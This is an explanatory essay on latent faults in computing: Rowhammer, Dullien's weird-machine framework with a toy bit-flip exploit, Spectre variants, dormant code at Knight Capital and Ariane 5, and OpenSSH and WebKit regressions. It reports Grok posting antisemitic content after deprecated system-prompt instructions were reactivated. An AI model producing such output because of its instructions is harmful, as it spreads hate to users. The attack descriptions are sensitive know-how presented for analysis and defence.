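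They also ran the attack with ECC turned off, which is the default on this card. Turning it on would have corrected these single flips, but it would have used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. One later attack altered the tables that determine which program may use which part of memory, and another, GDDRHammer, produced 34 times as many flips as the original. Even so, *GPUThor* (2026) concludes that ECC had been sufficient against the four attacks before it, which caused only tens of flips in each section of memory. It presents a new attack that uses less regular activation patterns and targets cards with ECC turned on. If flips become common enough for several to fall in one block, the assumption behind the code will no longer hold, as happened on ordinary computers.

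### When margins and shielding are enough

Engineers can reasonably reply that a coupling is safe as long as it is too weak to change the outcome. Ordinary digital electronics depends on this. A logic gate drives its transistors to one of two extremes, so a small disturbance does not turn a 0 into a 1. Designers also avoid arrangements in which the gates would stop behaving like gates. Thompson removed these restrictions on purpose, and he points out that without them a human designer would have to consider every electrical interaction on the chip at once. His circuit is therefore weak evidence about conventionally designed chips.

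The Apollo programmers also had a margin of spare computing time. They did not know what might slow the computer down, so they simulated a loss of time without specifying its cause and required the landing program to tolerate a loss of about 10%. According to Eyles, the spare time was more than 15% early in the descent and perhaps 13% once the landing radar was supplying data. It fell to 10% or less when the astronaut Buzz Aldrin called up a display that compared the radar's altitude with the computed one. The first two alarms came while he was using that display.

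The margin was too small, but the landing continued because the programmers had also planned for overload. The first two restarts dropped the optional display, which left enough capacity for the remaining work. In the next phase of the landing, the essential work alone was too much. Three alarms came within about 40 seconds and stopped only after Neil Armstrong took over part of the steering, which reduced the load. Engineers can only guess how much margin an unknown coupling will require, so it helps if the system can also handle exceeding that margin safely.

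Shielding has a similar limit, since engineers have to know what they are shielding against. Layzell's laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains, yet some of his oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Thompson proposed making evolved circuits less fragile by testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would then score badly. He warned that this might not work, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

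The case for a bound is strongest when engineers know the mechanism and can measure the quantity that drives it. Rowhammer now meets both conditions. *PVAC* (2026) starts from the observation that no bit flips while the number of activations stays below the threshold, so a memory that counts activations and refreshes the neighbouring rows in time can prevent the effect. The DDR5 standard now includes *per-row activation counting*, which gives every row its own counter. Spreading activations over many rows overwhelmed the small tracking circuits but would not overwhelm these counters. In 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used per-row counting.

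Counting also works only if the threshold is low enough for the weakest row in the memory. The safe threshold varies with the chip and its temperature, and one based on average rows or normal use would leave some rows exposed. An ordinary program might never activate the weakest row often enough to matter, but an attacker can test the memory until they find it.

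## Software as a restriction on a general-purpose machine

Whether a flipped bit lets someone take over a computer depends on what the program does next with data its author never planned for. Thomas Dullien, who with Seaborn had used Rowhammer to gain control of an operating system, gave a general account of this in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017).

Dullien starts with the machine the programmer wants, which does one particular job, and calls it the *intended finite-state machine*. It has a fixed set of states, and its rules give the next state and the output for every possible input. Usually the programmer has only a general-purpose processor, so they write a program that makes the processor imitate the intended machine. Dullien argues that nobody can define a software flaw without referring to the intended machine, because a flaw is a departure from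 what a correct version would have done.

On this view, a program restricts a device that could do almost anything to a small part of its possible behaviour. The rest is suppressed but still present, much as a language model may keep capabilities that safety training discourages.

### Valid, transitory and weird states

Two mappings connect the intended machine to the processor. One maps each intended state to all the processor states that can represent it. There are often many; for example, memory can hold the items of a set in any order. The other maps a processor state back to the intended state it represents. This mapping is partial, because many processor states represent no intended state. Dullien calls the valid processor states, those that do represent one, "sane".

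A processor also passes through meaningless states during ordinary work. When a program stores two numbers, for example, it has briefly written only the first. Such a state is *transitory* if, whatever input arrives, the processor must reach the next valid state before it produces any output. A state that is neither valid nor transitory is a *weird state*. Dullien thinks programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states, but memory disturbance or a damaged file on a disk can also cause them.

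The processor applies the next instruction to whatever the memory cells contain, without checking whether that state means anything. An instruction for removing an item from a list still runs when the list is corrupt, and it usually turns one weird state into another. The inputs determine which parts of the program run, so anyone who sends inputs is in effect choosing a sequence of operations.

Dullien defines the *weird machine* as the computing device that arises when a program's ordinary transitions act on weird states. Nobody designed it, so an attacker has to work out what each of its "instructions" does. An *exploit* is a program for this machine, written as a series of inputs, that breaks a security property of the intended machine. The term "weird machine" is older than Dullien's definition, and Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces it to a 2009 talk.

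### A device that stores secrets

Dullien's worked example is a device that accepts pairs of 32-bit numbers, each pair consisting of a password and a secret. If the password is new, the device stores the pair. Otherwise, it prints the secret already stored with that password and deletes the stored pair. The device can hold up to 5,000 pairs, and neither number may be zero.

The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess. A defender picks a password and a secret at random and stores them. The attacker may send inputs before and after that. If the attacker sends *n* inputs in all, the chance of obtaining the secret must be at most *n*/2³².

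A toy computer with 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each runs the device. Its memory can be in 2^2,097,152 different states, while the intended device has fewer than 2^320,000.

Dullien then allows the attacker to stop the program once, at any point, flip one bit of their choice, and resume it. The bit can be anywhere in memory except the first seven cells, which stand in for the processor's registers. In an earlier talk, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (2016), he used a weaker attacker, who could flip the bit only while the device was waiting for input.

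He wrote two versions of the program. The faster one uses *linked lists*. Each block of three cells holds a password, a secret and a link, which is the number of the cell where the next block begins. One list connects the blocks in use and another connects the free ones.

Against this version, the attacker first stores and retrieves pairs of their own until one of their blocks sits directly before the defender's and a second links to the first. All of this is normal use, and the device is still in a valid state. Counting from the start of the storage area, the attacker's first block occupies cells 6 to 8 and the defender's begins at cell 9. The attacker then flips the last bit of the link, changing it from 6 to 7, so the device starts reading the block one cell too late.

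| Cell | Contents | Role before the flip | Role after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Password | Skipped |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Secret | Password |
| 8 | Link | Link | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Password of the next block | Link |

The attacker enters their own secret as a password. It matches cell 7, so the device prints cell 8 and returns the "block" to the free list. In doing so, it writes the number of the first free cell, 12, into what it treats as the link, which overwrites the defender's password. The attacker then enters 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret. The whole attack takes nine inputs and one flipped bit. The device runs only its own instructions, along paths the programmer wrote, so a defence that only stops attackers from diverting a program would not have helped.

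The slower version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning each time. No cell contains the location of another cell, and Dullien proves that the same attacker gains almost nothing. If the flip changes one of the attacker's own passwords or secrets, the attacker could have made the same change by retrieving the pair and storing an altered version. If it changes the defender's password, the attacker does not know the new one either. Two kinds of flip do lead to weird states, in which two pairs share a password or a pair has a secret of zero. The device then either returns to a valid state or stays in a weird state of the same harmless kind. The talk also covers flips in an empty pair, which at worst make the device print a zero.

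The proof shows that an attacker without the flip could get the same results with at most 10,000 extra inputs, most of which fill earlier places in the array with dummy pairs and then empty them. There are about 4.3 billion possible passwords, so 10,000 extra guesses raise the chance of success by just over two in a million.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that the array program is secure when nobody flips a bit, and Dullien leaves the reader to check his list of possible flips against the code. The proof covers only one flip. The toy computer keeps its program separate from its data, so the attacker cannot alter the instructions, which might be possible on a computer that holds both in the same memory. The security property covers only secrecy. An attacker who flips a bit in the defender's password learns nothing, but the defender can no longer retrieve the secret with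 the old password.

In the talk, Dullien distinguishes provable correctness from non-exploitability, which are easy to confuse. A program is *provably correct* if no path through the software leads to a weird state. It is *non-exploitable* if every weird state that a given attacker can reach leads back harmlessly to a valid one. A linked-list program could be provably correct and still reveal its secrets after a single bit flips.

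The property also does not cover timing. The array version takes longer to find a password near the end of the array, so anyone who can measure the delay learns something about where the pair is. This hardly matters in a toy example, but a long series of attacks on real processors has exploited timing differences.

### Work that the processor discards

*Computing with Time* (Evtyushkin, Benjamin and colleagues, 2021) describes a processor as having two layers. The *architectural* layer consists of the registers, the memory and the position in the program, which programs use directly and manufacturers document well. The *microarchitectural* layer underneath consists of the caches, buffers and prediction circuits that make the processor fast. Programs cannot read this layer directly, and it is supposed to affect only how long they take to run.

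One method in the lower layer is *speculative execution*. Suppose a program may read an entry in a table only after checking that the entry number is in range. The processor predicts the result of the check and carries on without waiting for it. This saves time if the prediction was right, and if it was wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the correct path.

The discarded work can still leave a trace in the *cache*, a small, fast store for recently used data. If the processor read a secret beyond the end of the table and used it to choose which other piece of memory to load, that piece stays in the cache. An attacker can time later reads to find which piece loads quickly, and infer the secret from that.

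In 2018, researchers disclosed two kinds of attack based on this effect, Spectre and Meltdown. Spectre relies on a wrong prediction like the one above. In Meltdown, the processor kept working with data that the program had no permission to read, and enforced the restriction only afterwards. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, points out that the techniques were not new, but that combining them did more harm than people had thought possible. She describes Meltdown-type flaws as tractable, in contrast to the Spectre type.

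Spectre does not fit Dullien's definition exactly. After the processor discards the speculative work, its registers and memory are correct, so the state would count as valid under his mapping. The secret remains in a part of the processor that the mapping does not cover. He excluded such side-channel attacks from his framework in a 2018 blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*.

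Evtyushkin and colleagues extended the idea to the lower layer. They treated a variable as a 1 if it was in the cache and a 0 otherwise, and combined these values through the side effects of ordinary instructions to compute a standard cryptographic function. They aimed to hide what a program does from tools that examine only the architectural layer. Because they wrote the programs themselves, the result shows what the lower layer can compute but not how to break into someone else's program.

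### Why the fixes did not close the class

Most later Spectre attacks concern *indirect branches*, jumps whose destination the program works out as it runs. The processor predicts the destination from earlier jumps, and an attacker tries to influence, or "train", the prediction. The usual target is the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which can read all of memory. *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026) traces the fixes designers made and how attackers got round them.

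| Defence | What it took for granted | What got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace indirect jumps with return instructions | Attackers cannot train the predictions for returns | Retbleed |
| Clean the predictor for returns on entering the kernel | Nothing plants a false prediction afterwards | Inception |
| Separate the kernel's predictions from those of other programs | Other programs cannot steer them through the record of recent jumps | Branch History Injection |
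| Clear or isolate that record as well | The kernel does not mistrain itself | Training Solo (2025) |
| Separate the kernel's predictions in hardware | The predictor has finished updating before the kernel takes over | Branch Privilege Injection (2025) |

Each defence blocked one way of planting a prediction, but the processor still made predictions and left traces. Changes that improve prediction can add new ways to plant one. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports that two features meant to make the record of past jumps more accurate made new attacks of this kind possible.

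Trujillo and Yan then looked for an assumption that several defences shared. Many of them clean or isolate the predictor, which works only if nothing disturbs it before the kernel uses it. There is always a gap before that use, and an ordinary program can set a timer that interrupts the kernel during the gap. The kernel's own interrupt handler then disturbs the predictor. People had assumed that such interrupts added only noise.

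On one AMD processor, the gap was only two instructions wide, but the researchers still exploited it to read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second. They found the file containing the administrator's scrambled password in five of ten attempts. Clearing the predictor again after each interrupt might help, but MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* warns that on Intel processors this could make the attack more reliable, because the attack depends on the interrupt always leaving the same state behind.

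Two other findings from August 2026 showed supposed protections failing. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) says many people regarded commercial chips based on RISC-V, an open processor design, as too simple to be vulnerable. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that the researchers found all the major Spectre variants on these chips and read kernel memory from one at 338 bytes a second. Software defences for other designs did not transfer directly. The second finding, reported by The Hacker News, was a remote Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' programs side by side. The attack leaked an access token from a neighbouring program at 12 bits a second.

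The next variant, Branch Target Reuse, became public on 29 September, the date of Kovacs's report *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (2026). It involves compilers that produce machine code while a program is running, such as those in web browsers. The compiler replaces old code with new code at the same address, but the processor may still hold a prediction of where a jump in the old code led. It can then briefly start executing from the middle of a new instruction, reading the bytes as a different instruction. Spider's Web's *Nowa metoda ataku na procesory* (2026) compares this to a familiar software error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The stale prediction is a latent condition that is harmless until other code occupies the old address.

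Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* explains that the researchers saw the underlying behaviour on Intel, AMD and Arm processors but built the complete Linux attack only for Intel. Linux developers responded by clearing the predictions whenever the kernel reuses such memory.

Manufacturers can fairly object that a new technique is not always a new flaw. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution*, a response to another Spectre technique, classifies that technique as an extension of known problems that existing guidance still covers. Intel likewise told Trujillo and Yan that their attack required no new mitigation, although AMD released a patch. The fixes have probably made Spectre harder to use without eliminating it, since the attacks are slow and most require the attacker to be running code on the machine already.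 But slowness is little protection for something as short as a password or access token.

Dullien had seen the same pattern in software defences. He writes that many of them prevent one program from running on the weird machine but leave the machine intact, so an attacker only has to find another program once. He prefers defences that detect whole classes of weird states and stop execution. For Spectre, the equivalent would be to stop the processor from predicting or from leaving traces. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on the work of Evtyushkin and colleagues, says there is no obvious way to suppress the effect without giving up the complexity that makes processors fast.

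### Unexpected computing power

People often confuse weird machines with *Turing-completeness*, a system's ability to run any program, given unlimited memory. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue, lists systems that turned out to have this ability, including PowerPoint animations and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. The catalogue presents accidental computing power as a serious security problem.

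Dullien rejects that inference in his blog post. He argues that an attacker cares about which states they can reach, and that a system can compute a great deal without reaching a harmful one. The attack on the storage device supports his argument, since it used nine inputs and nothing like general computation. In the talk, he adds that it is trivial to design a Turing-complete machine that violates no security property.

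The catalogue partly answers this. Attackers who can run a program inside their target can calculate what to do next instead of guessing. In one of its examples, attackers built a small computer out of the operations in an image-compression format and used it to hack dissidents' devices. They still needed a memory error to get in, but the computer made that error far more useful.

### Simpler inputs and better models

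Weird states are more common in some software than in other software, and some researchers try to design them out. In *language-theoretic security*, a program treats its valid inputs as a formal language and checks each input completely before acting on it. Dartmouth's synopsis of the approach recommends keeping that language simple enough that a checker can be generated automatically. For the most complex languages, no program can reliably separate valid inputs from invalid ones, no matter how much it is tested. According to the synopsis, removing weird machines is hard above a certain level of complexity and may be impossible.

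This should prevent many of the mistakes that let a malformed file or message corrupt a program. It would not have protected the linked-list device, because every input in that attack was a well-formed pair of numbers and the corruption came from the memory. The remedy there was a simpler but slower data structure.

Formal proof can go further and exclude every software path to a weird state, but only on the machine as the proof models it. Evtyushkin and colleagues give the example of *proof-carrying code*, in which an untrusted program comes with a proof that it will obey certain rules. The proof assumes that the processor behaves as its model does. That assumption turned out to be false for much earlier work, because the models left out speculative execution, which Spectre exploits.

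Researchers have since begun to use models in which the processor can run ahead of the program, and Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues survey attempts to re-establish provable guarantees on them. Such a proof is useful because it rules out every attack that works through the mechanisms in the model. But the model's designers have to know about those mechanisms, and manufacturers publish little about the lower layer beyond a textbook description. A model that includes every documented form of prediction can still omit a buffer that only the manufacturer knows about.

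## Functions switched off but left in place

Many programs also contain functions that, unlike weird machines, were designed deliberately, then abandoned after years of use. A *dormant function* is code or equipment that is still in place and able to run, though its owners no longer intend to run it.

Engineers can retire a function in three ways, each of which leaves something different behind. People may loosely call any of them "removing" the function. In a program, the switch for a function is often a *flag*, a stored value such as "yes" or "no".

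| Act | On a power press | In a program | What can bring the function back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling | Lock the selector at single stroke | Set the flag to "no" | Somebody changes the setting |
| Making unreachable | Disconnect the selector from the circuit for continuous running | Take out every instruction that starts the function | Somebody adds a new path to it |
| Deleting | Take the circuit out of the cabinet | Erase the code from every copy of the program | Somebody reinstalls an old copy |

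An owner can also simply stop using a function, which does none of these things.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker whose trades made up about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

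The function, called Power Peg, was part of an automated router that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. The router could split one customer order, the "parent", into many smaller "child" orders. As the exchanges filled the child orders, a counter in Power Peg added up the shares and stopped the function once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program, to use it in another application, and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, but this had no effect as long as nothing started the function.

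In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange announced a new program for small investors' orders, to begin on 1 August. To take part, Knight wrote code that it meant to replace Power Peg in the router. The new code reused Power Peg's flag. An order with the flag set to "yes" would start the new code on an updated server, but would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code on the eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

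On the morning of 1 August, Knight received some orders for the new program that were for trading before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

Seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not send that information to the router.

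While looking for the cause, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that were working. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad update, but that version had run safely for years only because no orders set the flag that started Power Peg. Orders were now setting it, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, Power Peg sent millions of child orders while processing 212 customer orders, resulting in 4 million trades of more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. (The SEC's press release (2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the settlement order gives it as the number of completed trades.) The trades left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and $3.15 billion of short positions (shares sold without owning them) in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half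 of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC later fined the firm $12 million.

### Which change would have broken the chain

The SEC identifies several missed chances. A second technician could have noticed the server without the new code. Anyone monitoring the emails would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. If Knight had repaired it, Power Peg might still have started in 2012, but it would have stopped after filling each order.

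jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a blog post from the week of the order, ranks the mistakes. The blogger considers the missing test in 2005 the biggest failure and the missing check in 2012 perhaps the least serious, because any code left in a system needs testing even if nobody uses it.

Both accounts omit the easiest change, which was to give the new code its own flag. Nothing would then have triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. That server might still have mishandled the orders, but probably not by sending them repeatedly. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would also have worked if the deletion had reached every server, unlike Knight's attempt in 2012, which missed one.

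All of these remedies depend on somebody thinking about Power Peg or the update. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the flood whatever its cause, and the SEC faults Knight for having no such check. No earlier check could have seen the excess orders, because the router itself created them. The blogger objects that code called only by other code does not normally repeat earlier checks, just as a program doesn't ask for a password again in every routine. That is fair for checks on incoming orders, which were all genuine, but it does not apply to a check on the router's output. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading.

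### Ariane 501

The function that led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, no longer had any purpose on that rocket. It was still running, as the specification required, so it was not dormant in the strict sense.

The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one in reserve. Before launch, an alignment function in each unit worked out which way was down and which way was north, assuming the rocket was standing still. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the function kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight, when its results were meaningless, because of a requirement from earlier Ariane rockets. On those rockets, keeping the alignment running let launch teams resume a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes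 or more. They used this feature once, in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it so that the software would stay the same as on Ariane 4. The board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well unless they had to.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The alignment function was set to stop about 40 seconds after lift-off. At about 30 seconds, it tried to convert a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. The value was too large, and this caused an error. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that the cause was probably a random hardware fault and the other unit could take over. But the reserve unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction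 of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned sharply and broke up.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause an error of this kind and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, because they believed that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were right about the horizontal value on Ariane 4. The board concluded that a ground test with Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the problem. It also said the decision to shut down the processor "finally proved fatal", since a unit that kept sending its best estimates might have saved the flight.

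The board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function at lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight unless it was needed. Switching off the function would have prevented the failure even if nobody had anticipated the overflow.

### Grok's deprecated instructions

Text can also be a dormant function if a program acts on it. Developers usually give a chatbot a *system prompt*, written instructions that the language model receives along with the user's message. On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Later that month, xAI blamed old instructions for this behaviour.

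Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that Grok depended on. The update unexpectedly added a set of *deprecated* instructions, meaning ones developers have marked as no longer for use, which stayed active for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI ran experiments that included *ablations*, in which researchers remove one part at a time and see what changes. It identified three passages that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these made Grok go along with extremist posts instead of refusing. The company said it had since removed the deprecated code and restructured the system.

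If this is right, Grok failed in much the same way as Knight's router, because an update made something old take effect again. The evidence is much weaker, though, because the explanation for Grok comes from the company responsible, whereas the SEC investigated Knight. There is also a competing explanation, since *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend and told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The historian Angus Johnston called the company's account "easily falsified", according to *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

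Both explanations could be true, since the deliberate change and the old instructions would have pushed Grok in the same direction. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, as long as Grok could support them with evidence. That suggests the public instruction alone was not enough to cause the worst posts, although xAI changed other instructions at the same time.

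### Fixes that later edits undid

A *regression* occurs when a later change brings back a defect that developers had fixed. In July 2024, the security company Qualys disclosed one in OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to computers over a network. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) traces it to a flaw that Mark Dowd reported in 2006.

OpenSSH's server gives each visitor a limited time to log in, normally 120 seconds. When the time runs out, an alarm interrupts whatever the server is doing and starts a routine to end the connection. In the flawed versions, this routine also wrote a message to the system log, which on many Linux systems involves reserving or releasing memory. If the alarm came while the server was halfway through reserving memory itself, the logging code worked from inconsistent records of which memory was free. In Dullien's terms, the server was in a weird state.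 Qualys showed that an attacker could use this to take full control of the machine without logging in.

The 2006 fix put a condition, `#ifdef DO_LOG_SAFE_IN_SIGHAND`, around the logging code in a function named `sigdie()`, so that the compiler included the code only on systems where logging during an alarm was safe. On other systems, the function just ended the process. In October 2020, a developer reorganizing the logging system accidentally deleted the line with the condition. The compiler then included the logging code on those other systems too, and the flaw was back for nearly four years.

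The 2006 fix had made the unsafe code unreachable in the finished program but left it in the source file, so this was also the return of a dormant function.

Qualys carried out the attack only on 32-bit Linux systems in virtual machines and had just started on the harder 64-bit version. The company called the flaw a single slip in an "otherwise near-flawless implementation". OpenBSD, the operating system whose developers maintain OpenSSH, was not vulnerable because its alarm routine used a safer logging method.

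DShield's *SSH "regreSSHion" Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH* comments that old flaws return "somewhat regularly" in software when developers do not add tests for their fixes. A test that only tried to make the server fail might not have helped much here, because the failure occurs only if the alarm arrives at a precise moment. Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average. A test that checked whether the alarm routine could reach the logging code would have been more likely to catch the flaw.

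Developers of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, lost a fix even though they had added a test with it, according to Stone (2022), a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team. WebKit counts how many parts of the program are using a piece of data and releases the memory when the count reaches zero. In 2013, researchers found that some code used a saved page state without being counted, so the browser could release the memory too early. The developers corrected every route to the flaw and explained the change.

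In October 2016, a developer working on error handling also tidied up some apparently unrelated code for page history. That change was harmless by itself, but it probably made one of the 2013 protections look unnecessary. In December, another large edit removed that protection and brought the flaw back. Attackers exploited it before Apple fixed it again in January 2022.

The old test did not crash the vulnerable version because it used a different route to the flaw, which other protections still blocked. Reviewers also had little chance of spotting the mistake, because the December edit changed 95 files and added or removed more than 2,600 lines. Stone thinks nobody could have understood the security implications of every change.

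### How often patched flaws return

Google's researchers count *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. They call a zero-day a *variant* if it closely resembles a previously reported flaw. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) gives the figures for 2020. Another post (Stone, 2022) covers the first half of 2022, and *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) covers all of 2022.

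| Period | Zero-days detected in attacks | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The shares are high, though the first half of 2022 seems to have been unusual, judging by the figure for the whole year. They depend on what counts as a variant. Stone doubts that one of the six flaws from 2020 was really exploited. Another was in Apple's version of some font software. The earlier flaw was in Microsoft's separate version of the same original code, so Apple may not have had a patch to apply. Without these two, the share for 2020 falls to about 17%.

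Attackers often use close relatives of known flaws, but most of these variants come from incomplete fixes rather than from fixed flaws returning. For one iPhone flaw, for instance, the developers had added a check for sizes that were too large but not for sizes that were too small. Of the 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022, nine were variants, but only two (11% of the 18) were flaws whose fix had later been lost. These were the WebKit flaw and a Windows flaw called PetitPotam.

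Even that figure does not give the chance that a particular fix will fail. That chance is the number of failed fixes divided by the number of fixes made, but Google divides by the number of zero-days detected. If software makers had fixed 10,000 flaws and attackers later exploited variants of 17 of them, the failure rate would be 0.17%, even though variants made up 41% of the zero-days. The counts also omit regressions that nobody exploited and attacks that nobody detected.

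The shares in the table are also several years old, and the number of zero-days has grown since. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. About 22 of the 2025 cases would be variants if the share were a quarter, and about 37 if it matched the 2022 rate.

Some of the variants in Stone's 2020 count were in software that had outlived its main purpose. JScript, an old engine for running scripts in web pages, was still switched on by default in Internet Explorer 11. Between December 2018 and January 2020, researchers caught the same attackers exploiting four similar flaws in it. One of Microsoft's patches did not stop the attack it was written for. Disabling JScript would have blocked all four attacks without anyone having to find every variant.

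### Why engineers leave old code in place

Deleting code can also cause failures, as it did in OpenSSH and WebKit. Both deletions were the kind of cleanup that critics of old code ask for. The single line deleted from OpenSSH did nothing visible in normal use. In WebKit, the developer who removed the protection had looked at how the rest of the program used that function and concluded that nothing needed the protection.

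A function that seems unused may also share parts with code that is still in use. By 2005, another application at Knight was using Power Peg's counter, so deleting all the old code could have broken that application. Sometimes the function itself turns out to be useful, as the countdown feature did on one Ariane launch. Changing proven software also means testing it again. The Ariane 5 engineers must have thought that leaving the alignment function alone was the cautious choice.

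A compromise between leaving code alone and deleting it is to disable it in the source code. The blogger who wrote about Knight would have turned Power Peg into a comment, which the compiler ignores, or disabled it with a condition. This is safer than leaving it ready to run on a server, and it is easy to reverse if somebody needs the function again. But this is also easy to do by accident, as happened in OpenSSH, where the developers had used this kind of condition.

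Someone who deletes old code usually gets the blame if something breaks the next day, while the harm from leaving it may come years later and affect someone else. But deletion probably gets harder with time, as the people who understood the code leave and other programs start to depend on it. Knight could have deleted Power Peg most easily in 2003, before the firm moved the counter.

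## Small failures that safety mechanisms hide

Knight's old code had no effect for years because nothing started it. A *masked fault*, by contrast, would cause trouble at once, but a safety mechanism hides its effects, so nobody repairs it. Suppose a power press has two guard switches, either of which can keep the clutch off. If the contacts of one weld together, the press still runs normally and nobody has a reason to open the cabinet, but only the other switch now protects the operator.

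Designers add spare parts and error checks so that a system can survive small failures, a property called *fault tolerance*. But a failure that causes no trouble gives no sign that something needs repair, and spare parts protect people much less if nobody replaces the ones that fail. Suppose a system has two channels and stops only when both are down. Each channel fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and no single cause can disable both. If technicians replace a failed channel within ten hours, the other has about a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in the meantime, and the system runs for about 5 million hours on average before it stops. If the first failure stays hidden and nobody repairs it, the system runs for 15,000 hours on average, only 50% longer than with a single channel.

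### A Boeing 777 near Perth

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur suddenly pitched up and climbed steeply without a command from its crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the upset to an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier.

The accelerometer was one of six in the air data inertial reference unit, which supplies the flight computers and autopilot with measurements of the aircraft's motion. The unit also had six gyroscopes and four processors. When a part failed, the software excluded it and used the others, so airlines could postpone repairs and keep to their schedules.

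| Date | What happened in the unit | What people could see |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2001 | Accelerometer 5 failed and the unit excluded it | A maintenance message, readable on the ground |
| 16 November 2004 | A processor failed | Nothing new |
| 30 May 2005 | A gyroscope failed | Nothing new |
| 1 August 2005 | Accelerometer 6 failed and the unit began using accelerometer 5 again | A status message in the cockpit |

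The airline had to replace the unit within three days of a status message, but had no deadline after a maintenance message. Boeing told the investigators that when there was only a maintenance message, airlines decided whether to remove a unit "on an economic basis, not a safety basis".

The software had an error that appeared after a *power cycle*, a shutdown and restart of the aircraft's electrical system. A maintenance computer still had a record that accelerometer 5 had failed, but the unit's software did not check that record when it started up. The part of the software that chose sensors for the flight controls therefore treated accelerometer 5 as usable. This made no difference until accelerometer 6 failed in flight. The software correctly excluded number 6, but it started using number 5 again.

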